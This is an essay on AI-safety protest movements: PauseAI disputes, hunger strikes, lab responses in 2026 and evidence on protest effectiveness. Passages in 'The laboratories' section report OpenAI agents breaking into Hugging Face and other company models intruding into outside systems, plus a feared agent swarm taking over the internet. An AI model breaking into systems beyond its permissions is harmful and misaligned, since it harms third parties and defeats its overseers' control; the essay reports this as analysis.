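A hunger strike on a public pavement is usually legal, but it may still put unfair pressure on its target. Gandhi, who fasted many times, considered hunger strikes coercive and violent, but thought fasts that applied moral pressure could be persuasive and nonviolent.

The hunger strikes of 2025 had elements of both coercion and persuasion. Guido Reichstadter tried to force a decision by saying he would fast until Dario Amodei agreed to meet him. Anthropic could ignore him for 30 days, and he stopped because, he later said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Michaël Trazzi's fast outside Google DeepMind was closer to persuasion, because he asked for a public promise and stopped when doctors advised him to.

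Lai's test for blockades also helps in judging hunger strikes. A striker who is prepared to die makes the target choose between granting a demand and letting someone die. This is blackmail unless the target should have granted the demand anyway, so it matters what the striker asks for. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI (2026)*, a study of disputes over AI systems, describes Reichstadter's demand as a pause until safety measures and regulation were in place. In his own statements, he went further and asked Anthropic to help end the race altogether. A striker who demands more needs to be surer that the company already has a duty to do it.

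The pressure is weaker than in the case of the abandoned dog, because the hunger striker can start eating again. But the security guard and the junior engineer who pass him every morning may feel it most, and neither can give him what he wants.

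## Disputes over radicalism among people who fear advanced AI

Many AI safety researchers and effective altruists fear the same catastrophe as the protesters but have stayed away from their marches. Some think a pause would make AI more dangerous. Others would welcome a pause but worry that they would lose the trust of officials and AI companies if they protested for one. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has been arguing with both groups since 2023.

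### The 2023 debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. Ben West, who organised it, wrote in *Debate series* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute's open letter would probably not stop anyone, but had made people take slowing AI seriously as a way to reduce existential risk.

In her essay for the debate, Elmore distinguished the inside game of seeking influence through jobs, research and private advice from the outside game of public pressure. She thought the AI safety community had played only the inside game, because before ChatGPT most people dismissed the danger as science fiction. Her model was the animal welfare movement. The Humane League asks food companies to treat animals better, but it also protests, and more radical activists may break into farms at night to film the conditions. Fear of being filmed gives companies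 a reason to settle with the Humane League. Elmore expected pressure on AI companies to help researchers in the same way. For example, ARC needed the companies' permission to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but a company worried about angry voters might beg to be tested.

She admitted that campaigning could turn AI risk into a partisan issue. In her nightmare scenario, Donald Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI", and his opponents would favour faster development just to oppose him. But she thought AI would become political whatever the activists did.

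In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose raised the familiar objections about stored-up hardware and less careful countries, but she also argued that a pause would hamper safety research. Researchers make AI safer by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would leave them with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align "pretty well". Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general system to study and mostly wrote theory, which she thought did little good and may have done harm.

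Belrose was also optimistic about training because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do to a child's brain. She expected training to remove any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings.

Later events support one half of her case better than the other. She was right that researchers learn from stronger models, since nobody could have used GPT-4 to study the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But training had not removed that behaviour, and OpenAI discovered it only after the agents had harmed another company.

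Belrose opposed even a worldwide pause, because a government powerful enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett discussed the same risk in his essay. Another contributor predicted that public pressure would make AI companies work on looking safe instead of being safe.

Elmore's essay was well received. *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists it with 263 points from readers' votes, slightly more than West's announcement. But readers may vote for an essay they find interesting without agreeing with it, and nobody appears to have published a poll of effective altruists or AI safety researchers on whether they support protest.

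### Inside game or outside game?

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives his personal view in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks has come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples include government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' own safety policies and chip export controls. He also thinks people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone should say so "loudly and repeatedly", because he sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. But he expects public argument to have limited effect while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths.

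Activists can answer that moderation has achieved little. The British institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and a company can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes. One reader in a LessWrong discussion said campaigners could fairly point to Anthropic's retreat from its original policy, for example. But working within institutions has also produced export controls, which are binding law.

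The usual objection to outside pressure, such as protests, is that it can harm the reputation of researchers who advise governments and need officials to consider them sober and reliable. An official who first hears about extinction from someone chained to a door may dismiss the next person who mentions it, whatever her credentials. A single organiser can therefore damage the standing of many people who never agreed to the protest. A critic called Mikhail raised this problem after PauseAI US published a mistaken description of a protest. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore says he wanted the effective altruism community to create "mechanisms" against such unilateral action. She answered that she had made an unfortunate mistake and tried hard to correct it.

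The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was the kind of event these critics feared. Goldman reports that the suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the place down. Some people online called him a "PauseAI activist", a label that PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disputes. Congressional offices still met volunteers from PauseAI US three and four days after the attack, which is some evidence against the worst fears about reputation. But a staffer who is polite to a constituent may still be wary of taking technical advice from an activist.

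Elmore argued in 2023 that radicals can help moderates. In her experience, the existence of radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access to institutions. Researchers call the effect of radicals on moderates, whether it helps or hurts them, the radical flank effect.

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI would rather divide the work among groups than choose between lobbying and organising the public. Groups such as ControlAI and MIRI would brief politicians and draft policy, and PauseAI would organise the voters who want that policy. They say PauseAI holds protests to show how many people care, and they leave rebellion to others.

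### Why some people changed their minds

Some sceptics became more favourable after meeting the activists. A MIRI employee who had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* knew PauseAI US mainly from arguments online before attending its Washington conference in April 2026. The employee agreed with the group's platform more than expected, and was particularly impressed that the organisers told volunteers to state their real fears to Congress. The employee found the phrase "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in Elmore's talk jarring, but the training taught people to hold polite, professional conversations. The demonstration outside the Capitol was the employee's first protest.

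Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had joined a protest much earlier, when he and Elmore demonstrated outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September 2023, according to Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. The dialogue's moderator had brought them together because he did not know what to think of such protests. Miles later spoke at PauseAI's training conference in London.

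Another participant in the London march of February 2026 had left AI research and development to volunteer full time for PauseAI, because protest seemed to get too little attention for the good it might do. Effective altruists often change careers for this kind of reason, although moving into protest is unusual. These are individual stories, and people who tried a protest and disliked it have less reason to write about it.

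### Should anyone work at the AI companies?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks technology like Anthropic's has a significant chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species". According to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, Elmore called his long post explaining the decision "grade A cope". The interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith but later found Elmore's harsher judgement clarifying.

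The best reason for someone like Carlsmith to join is that the company will build its systems anyway, and a worried employee may make them safer. Elmore's 2023 essay argued against this, saying that most people find it odd to help build a dangerous technology to protect them from it, so they may suspect that the researchers are insincere. Insiders may also come to share their employer's view of the risks, especially when they depend on it for their salary.

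In June 2025 Elmore wrote, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, of "a serious courage problem in Effective Altruism" and of the fear she saw when people considered opposing AI companies. Later, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she and Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk, debated whether to shame individuals who take jobs at these companies. Shapira objected when she claimed to know people's motives, but he credited her with making uncomfortable truths easier to say.

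In 2026 the rest of PauseAI publicly broke with her organisation, PauseAI US. The discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes PauseAI's explanation that attacking people's character is incompatible with nonviolence and drives away people it hopes to win over. PauseAI thought the AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, and it wanted to make that easy.

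Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the group's name to do it. He did not endorse every reason PauseAI gave, and other readers attacked those reasons. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence, since people need to judge each other's character to cooperate. Another suggested that organisations should stick to what companies have done and leave judgments of character to individuals.

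The fiercest argument was over punishment. A reader said that Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, including those who work on safety. The reader thought this would discourage useful cooperation, such as safety researchers at the companies writing papers that PauseAI could show to politicians. Another reader pointed out that the original tribunal executed a propagandist for a crime that had not existed when he committed it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the tribunal had to create a legal framework for prosecuting the Nazis because none existed. His defence would not justify punishing AI company employees for work that was legal when they did it, because the companies operate in countries with working courts.

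PauseAI US told volunteers in Washington that it does not work with AI companies and "cautiously" supports some technical safety research. A reader of the MIRI employee's account called this caution insane. The reader argued that only an international agreement could stop AI, so in the meantime the world needs as much research on controlling it as possible. The employee replied that some work called safety research mainly makes models more capable, but agreed that much of the rest is worth doing.

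### A halt, or rules that could pass?

Connor Leahy, who later ran ControlAI's American operation, complained about allies who want a halt but never ask for one. He and a co-author, who gives only the first name Gabe, had heard AI safety researchers, investors and politicians explain why. These people would like progress towards AGI to stop but think that is impossible, so they ask for something smaller and keep quiet about the rest to be taken seriously. If enough people do this, officials never learn how many experts want a halt, and a halt continues to look impossible.

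On the other side, Sneha Revanur of Encode seeks to make the practices of careful companies mandatory for all. This approach has helped pass laws, which no campaign for a halt has done. The contributor who warned about public pressure in 2023 also preferred a smaller demand, a pause that would begin only when tests showed a model had dangerous abilities.

Even people who like the idea of a pause may reject PauseAI's version of it. One LessWrong reader listed details that might put them off, such as its limits on the size of models and on publishing better algorithms. Another doubted that a more popular PauseAI was possible, because any organisation that acts has to choose a strategy and specific demands, which will alienate some natural supporters. Da Rui and Fournes accept this trade-off. They say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but that a movement can't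 unite behind a long list of policy options.

The choice matters less in a meeting with a politician, because a speaker can honestly say she wants a treaty but would accept an audit law for now. PauseAI US's volunteers did roughly this in Washington. Leahy told them that a hostile congressional staffer had asked him if he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that it would indeed be dumb for America to pause alone, and that the two countries should negotiate, as the superpowers had in the Cold War. By his account, the staffer became interested.

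### Marching with people who have other complaints

Joseph Miller was pleased that PauseAI UK had shared the London march of February 2026 equally with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against AI's present harms. One marcher who wrote about it on LessWrong was much less pleased. The marcher expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, but otherwise expects AI to do a lot of good. It was their first protest, and it felt good to walk among people who didn't want humanity to destroy itself.

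The speeches spoiled the mood. Speakers attacked monopolies and complained that new data centres would be powered by nuclear reactors, which the writer had no objection to. Somebody handed out leaflets against designer babies. The writer joined in with "Pause AI" but was furious at a chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement. The writer thought Fournes's speech was better, but most of the event seemed like a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, and the writer did not want to add to its numbers.

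In the group discussions afterwards, three people at the writer's table worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. People at another table agreed on only one demand, a way to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary listed extinction first, then many other concerns.

The writer still liked PauseAI and might march with it again, but probably not alongside a group they disliked. They said their feelings about having gone would depend partly on news coverage, because if reporters had described a march against billionaires, the writer had helped a cause they did not share.

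The full-time PauseAI volunteer answered that the march was aimed mainly at the public, journalists and politicians, rather than LessWrong readers. The volunteer said that more people had come and the message had suffered little, and thought that worries about losing control of one's job or daily life could lead people to worry about humanity losing control. Another marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. If so, Pull the Plug probably set the tone, and the alliance was less equal than Miller believed.

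People who fear extinction may also need their allies' skills. One reader remembered a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 where the best speaker by far was a woman who condemned violence against Palestinians. The reader wasn't sure her speech made sense there, but nobody else could match her passion. After the London march, PauseAI UK's members argued at length about whether to say "techbro". Wording matters to a coalition because a chant that offends a software engineer may drive away someone who could explain to politicians why AI is hard to control.

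### Why large funders have stayed away

Elmore says Open Philanthropy turned her down in 2023. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she calls its reasons "nonsensical" and claims it was really serving Anthropic's interests. ControlAI has also criticised Open Philanthropy severely. Transformer, which is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, noted that ControlAI devoted more than 500 words of one plan to this criticism.

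Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly why it refuses protest groups. It has said that it declines most proposals, for many different reasons, and that a refusal alone does not reveal which one applied. Muehlhauser's preference for work behind the scenes suggests that its staff expected other projects to do more good. To answer the suspicion that Open Philanthropy protects AI companies, Muehlhauser posted examples of its staff and grantees criticising them, though he later admitted that two of the people listed were included by mistake. The examples show that Open Philanthropy tolerates criticism of AI companies, but such criticism is much milder than trying to stop their work.

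Open Philanthropy also had to consider what its donors would fund. Its largest partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said good proposals for that work were scarcer than money, and that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for it. PauseAI spent far less than that in its first three years. Good Ventures may have similar reservations about protest, but Muehlhauser didn't say so.

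According to Elmore (2024), in *AMA*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave PauseAI US several small early grants but nothing in its main 2024 round, which surprised the organisation. In the discussion of the break between the two PauseAI organisations, a reader claimed that the fund had since refused to support any advocacy. According to the reader, it also refused to support anything resembling a call for violence, including jokes in which a fictional character recommends it. This account is second-hand, and the fund may describe its rules differently.

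Some individuals have donated money that institutions would not. Elmore told effective altruists in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that they should be ashamed of themselves. One reader reported donating $30,000 to PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts.

Her manner may also have cost the wider movement money. The reader who described the fund's rules thought PauseAI had disowned PauseAI US partly because it was afraid of upsetting large donors, whom Elmore had angered. PauseAI was running out of money, which gave it a motive, but it also had a plain reason to separate from an organisation that shared its name and that it could not control.

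## What the activism has changed

Donors deciding whether to pay for protest want to know whether it works. Four kinds of evidence would help to show that activists changed what a company or government did:

- The change came after the protest.
- The people who made the decision name the protest as a reason.
- Other causes explain the change less well.
- Similar companies or countries that faced no protest did not change in the same way.

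Few claims will have all four. Executives have reasons not to admit that pressure changed their decisions, and it is hard to find a major AI company that activists have not targeted. After PauseAI UK's letter, for instance, Google shared Gemini 3 Pro early, but it has not credited the letter, and other causes explain the decision about as well.

### The laboratories

In 2026 the people who run AI companies began asking for something that sounded like what activists had wanted since 2023. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published their petition to Washington, *Pacing the Frontier*. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved that day, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.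 People could therefore sign without wanting to slow down now.

The petition came 17 days after Stop the AI Race marched through San Francisco, but also about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It opens with a different concern, that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

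The petition had some support from AI company leaders. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios, and The Next Web lists Dario Amodei among the signatories. Google's staff took a bigger risk in 2018, when they told their employer to give up a military contract. Seventy signatories of the 2026 petition left public comments, which may show whether any of them credit the protesters.

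On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave as his reasons that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he did not cite protest. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He linked to the 2023 open letter only to say that pausing "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

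Dissent inside Anthropic may have mattered more than the marches. Jacob Coxon had resigned only days before Amodei's essay, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that Amodei repeats Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That timing fits the July attack as a cause better than it fits a protest movement that was already three years old. The San Francisco march that Africanews covered on 17 September came five days too late to influence the essay.

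Activists have a better claim to have kept the idea of a joint slowdown alive while the companies were rejecting it. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an agreement with authoritarian governments. Protesters had long wanted a verified halt and a treaty, so an executive looking for a plan in the summer of 2026 could draw on theirs. But Amodei could have found much the same plan in the history of arms control, and he compares his proposed speed limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. He also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his proposal omits the halt that activists care about most.

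The training pauses of the summer look even less like a response to protest. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Google has had no comparable known incident and apparently did not pause, although people have protested outside Google DeepMind since 2023 and two men fasted there. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals. Three companies are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that the incidents prompted the pauses.

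Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain that way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He said no incident had triggered the delay and Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment. He also asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Eleven days earlier, protesters outside Anthropic's office had demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Elliot Callender was a week into his hunger strike there.

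The timing suggests that the protests may have influenced Amodei, but he had already proposed such a speed limit in September and had other reasons to act. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), mentions warnings from researchers and the Democrats' coming control of Congress. Anthropic also had new public shareholders, whom it had told to expect a balance between safety and commercial interests.

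The protesters also got much less than they wanted. Anthropic now keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Ban RSI wants to keep such models out of AI research altogether. Callender was still fasting two days after the announcement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties. Stop the AI Race has been asking Amodei almost the same question since March. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have trade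 secrets to protect.

Anthropic has moved away from the activists in one respect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints from Nathan Calvin of Encode, including that the company's current safety policy abandons its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. That commitment would probably have survived if protest had much influence on Anthropic.

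### Laws and government promises

None of the laws that activists helped to pass imposes a pause. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosures from companies, and no government appears to have promised to halt frontier AI. Britain has refused to back a ban on superintelligence, and the Sanders bill, which would impose a pause, has not got beyond committee.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and reports of its terms mention no limit on training.

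The accord includes outside audits like those Encode demands, but without legal force. PauseAI got neither the halt nor the international agency it wants. Stop AI wants the government to close several of the companies that Trump invited to sign the accord. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed 17 days earlier, so it more likely came from the companies than from the protesters.

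A treaty looks no closer. Amodei welcomes a planned hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't limit anyone's training. Both governments also disliked his proposal to slow down, which is milder than a pause. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

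Activists may have had more success in changing the details of companies' proposals. In the autumn someone leaked a draft federal bill by Anthropic that, in Mowshowitz's account, would have overridden significant parts of state law, which could have undone some of Encode's work. Calvin criticised Anthropic's response to the leak, and Amodei answered him directly and at length. Amodei later wrote in his November essay that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The criticism may have influenced him, but he had also fought an attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, so he may simply have returned to his earlier view.

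The best-documented effects are in the British Parliament, where Iqbal Mohamed thanked PauseAI by name and Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill. Miller adds that several MPs who had signed the letter to DeepMind later spoke in the Westminster Hall debate. The activism clearly led to these actions, but a debate and a bill without government support place no legal obligations on anyone.

### Public opinion

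Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people react to AI protests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest thing. Kestin and Soares gave 89 people the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who wanted reducing that risk to be a global priority was already 93 per cent before the event and rose to 96 per cent.

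These people had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was measuring the response to his own book. We also can't tell from the survey whether the new opinions lasted. But newcomers to the subject changed their minds most, which is mildly encouraging for the talks that PauseAI's local groups give, though we can learn little from it about marches.

News seems to have moved more people than any protest. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation made safety concerns mainstream, and PauseAI UK's sign-ups surged in the same month.

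For now, the best evidence about the effects of AI safety activism comes from other movements, but researchers could run the missing experiments cheaply. They could show some people a report about the blockade of OpenAI and others a report about a lawful march, then ask everyone what they think of PauseAI. ControlAI could choose at random which politicians to approach first, then compare what they and the remaining politicians say about AI a few months later.

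### Does a radical group help a moderate one?

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's goal and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

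The radical tactics helped the moderate group. In the climate experiment, they raised its average support score from 69.3 to 73.2, and people's willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 48.9 to 53.1. In the animal rights experiment, which used a different scale, support rose from 5.01 to 5.25. Both increases in support are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, so people identified with them more. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99.

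In the experiments, a radical goal made no difference to support for the moderate group. If the same is true of AI activism, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban doesn't affect support for PauseAI, but its blockades might increase it slightly. The effect could be weaker than in the experiments, since a sit-in is much milder than throwing stones.

Simpson and colleagues admit that a contrast was more likely because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same. The reaction to the attack on Altman's home showed that this is a realistic danger for PauseAI.

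A real protest gave a similar result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Within two weeks, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify with and support Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, more than before. But the study had no comparison group that the news could not reach, and people who follow the news closely would also have heard about a United Nations climate summit held at the same time. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil also went with more support for climate policies among people who already identified strongly with climate campaigners, and with less support among those who did not.

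Other research is less encouraging. In three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause. They acknowledge in the abstract of *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* that such tactics do attract publicity. By contrast, Simpson and colleagues saw no such damage to the wider cause in their experiments.

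The benefit to moderates may also be brief and depend on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analyses 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, support for the moderate Fridays for Future briefly rose in the articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but fell in comments on right-leaning ones. Neither pattern appeared over longer periods. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments with fake newspaper articles. Moderates gained support in the experiment about food at a British university (485 participants), and radicals lost support in the one about fracking in the United States (455 participants). The German result is more worrying for PauseAI, which needs votes from both left and right for a treaty.

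### What large marches have done

It is hard to tell whether a march wins support or happens where support already exists. Researchers can get around this by comparing places where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry, because rain keeps some people at home whatever their politics. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five American studies that used this method.

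Where it rained on the Tea Party rallies of 2009, the Republicans' vote share at a later election was about 1.5 percentage points lower. Violent protests in the 1960s backfired, shifting the vote among white voters about 5.6 points away from what protesters wanted. Counties where it rained on the first Earth Day, in April 1970, had more birth defects ten years later, presumably because smaller demonstrations led to weaker protection from pollution. Rain on other days did not predict birth defects, which makes coincidence less likely. A study of Black Lives Matter failed the same check because rain in six of nine other periods also seemed to predict votes, so Dickens left the study out of his combined estimates.

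Dickens is about 90 per cent confident that protests work in some circumstances. He discloses that he gave money to PauseAI US and would prefer this to be true. He also tested how unpublished studies that found no effect could change his results. Adding one imaginary study of this kind for every real one halved his combined estimate, from 1.6 to 0.8 points of vote share or public support.

Correlations without such a check are weaker evidence. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), by an organisation that funds climate activists, cites a finding that American states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007. The number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. States with more climate protests may differ from others in many ways, so this is only weak evidence against lobbying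 by groups such as ControlAI.

The protests that Dickens reviewed were all large and nationwide, and their aims already had wide support. AI protests are tiny by comparison. In the study of the 2017 Women's March, an extra 1 per cent of the population marching raised the vote share of women and under-represented groups by 12.7 points. One per cent of Britain's population is nearly 700,000 people. TASS counted about a thousand protesters in London in November 2026, and if the effect were proportional, they would move the national vote by less than 0.02 points.

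Votes are also only a step towards what AI activists want. In a review that Dickens checked, Social Change Lab reported medium confidence that protest can influence voters and public opinion, but low confidence that it influences policy or policymakers' beliefs. Even those ratings may be too high. A commenter on *Protest movements how effective are they* objected that the group judged evidence partly by counting favourable studies. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would seem to show an effect by chance.

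### Tactics compared

The confidence ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and they apply to groups of about the present size.

| Tactic | Cost | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Little for each signatory | The 2023 letter drew wide attention; no major company paused | High for attention, low for company conduct |
| Public talk | A volunteer's evening | Kestin and Soares: higher estimates of risk straight afterwards, no comparison group | Medium for a short-term change of mind, low for a lasting one |
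| Briefing politicians | About three staff for ControlAI's British campaign | More than 125 signatures, debates, a bill | High for getting AI discussed, low for a pause |
| Helping to write state laws | About ten staff at Encode | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Medium to high for disclosure rules, very low for a pause |
| Campaign over one broken promise | Part of PauseAI UK's £100,000 a year | Google named its outside testers | Medium for disclosure, low for earlier testing |
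| Lawful march | An afternoon for each marcher, plus organisers' time | Dickens: large American marches moved votes; AI marches are far smaller | Medium for recruiting members, low for policy |
| Resigning in public | A job, and perhaps shares | Sign-ups and press coverage after Coxon left; Amodei's similar diagnosis | Medium for attention, low to medium for company conduct |
| Blockade | Arrest, trial and possibly jail | Simpson and colleagues: slightly more support for moderates, less for the radicals | Low for helping moderates, very low for stopping work |
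| Hunger strike | Danger to the striker's health | Press coverage; no company is known to have met a striker's demand | Medium for attention, very low for company conduct |

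## What anti-nuclear, climate and anti-GMO campaigns suggest

Protesters have campaigned against frontier AI for less than four years, which is too short to show whether they can stop it. Earlier movements tried to stop nuclear weapons, genetically modified (GM) crops and fossil fuels, and historians and social scientists have had more time to debate the results.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the groups asked both countries to stop. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Wittner, describes how her four-page proposal of April 1980 grew into a national campaign with one demand, that both sides halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

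Supporters of a nuclear freeze first took the idea to local voters. In November 1980 they put it on the ballot in western Massachusetts, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and 59 of the 62 towns that voted backed it. Lovely (2026) points out in *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation, that the freeze won in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. In autumn 1982 it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it and lost in only three cities or counties. About a third of the American electorate could vote in these referendums. Polls that year and the next found support of around 72 per cent.

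On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people, by Wittner's figure, marched in New York in what was then the largest political rally in American history.

Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with a milder text, according to the roll-call database Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. On 4 May 1983 it passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that Reagan's supporters had amended the resolution so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Both sides claimed victory, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*.

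Twenty days later the House approved money for the MX, a new nuclear missile, by 239 to 186 (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). At least 80 members must have voted for both the freeze and the missile. Voting for the freeze evidently committed them to very little, and sceptics make the same complaint about signing ControlAI's statement. The Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution, Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the two governments never negotiated a freeze.

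### Did the movement change Reagan's mind?

Wittner thinks public pressure influenced nuclear policy. In April 1982, shortly after senators announced a nuclear freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This is unusually good evidence because Reagan himself privately connected the decision to public pressure. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, also said that he had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations into his thinking.

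Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, disputes how much credit the nuclear freeze movement deserves. As early as 1945, Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, and he believed that building more of them would push the Soviet Union into negotiating cuts. His advisers treated the freeze as a threat to his re-election and tried to divide its religious supporters by drawing attention to abortion. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped organise the protests, though the FBI found that the Soviet Union did not control the movement. The arms build-up continued throughout, and Peterson argues that the movement had lost its force before the 1984 campaign.

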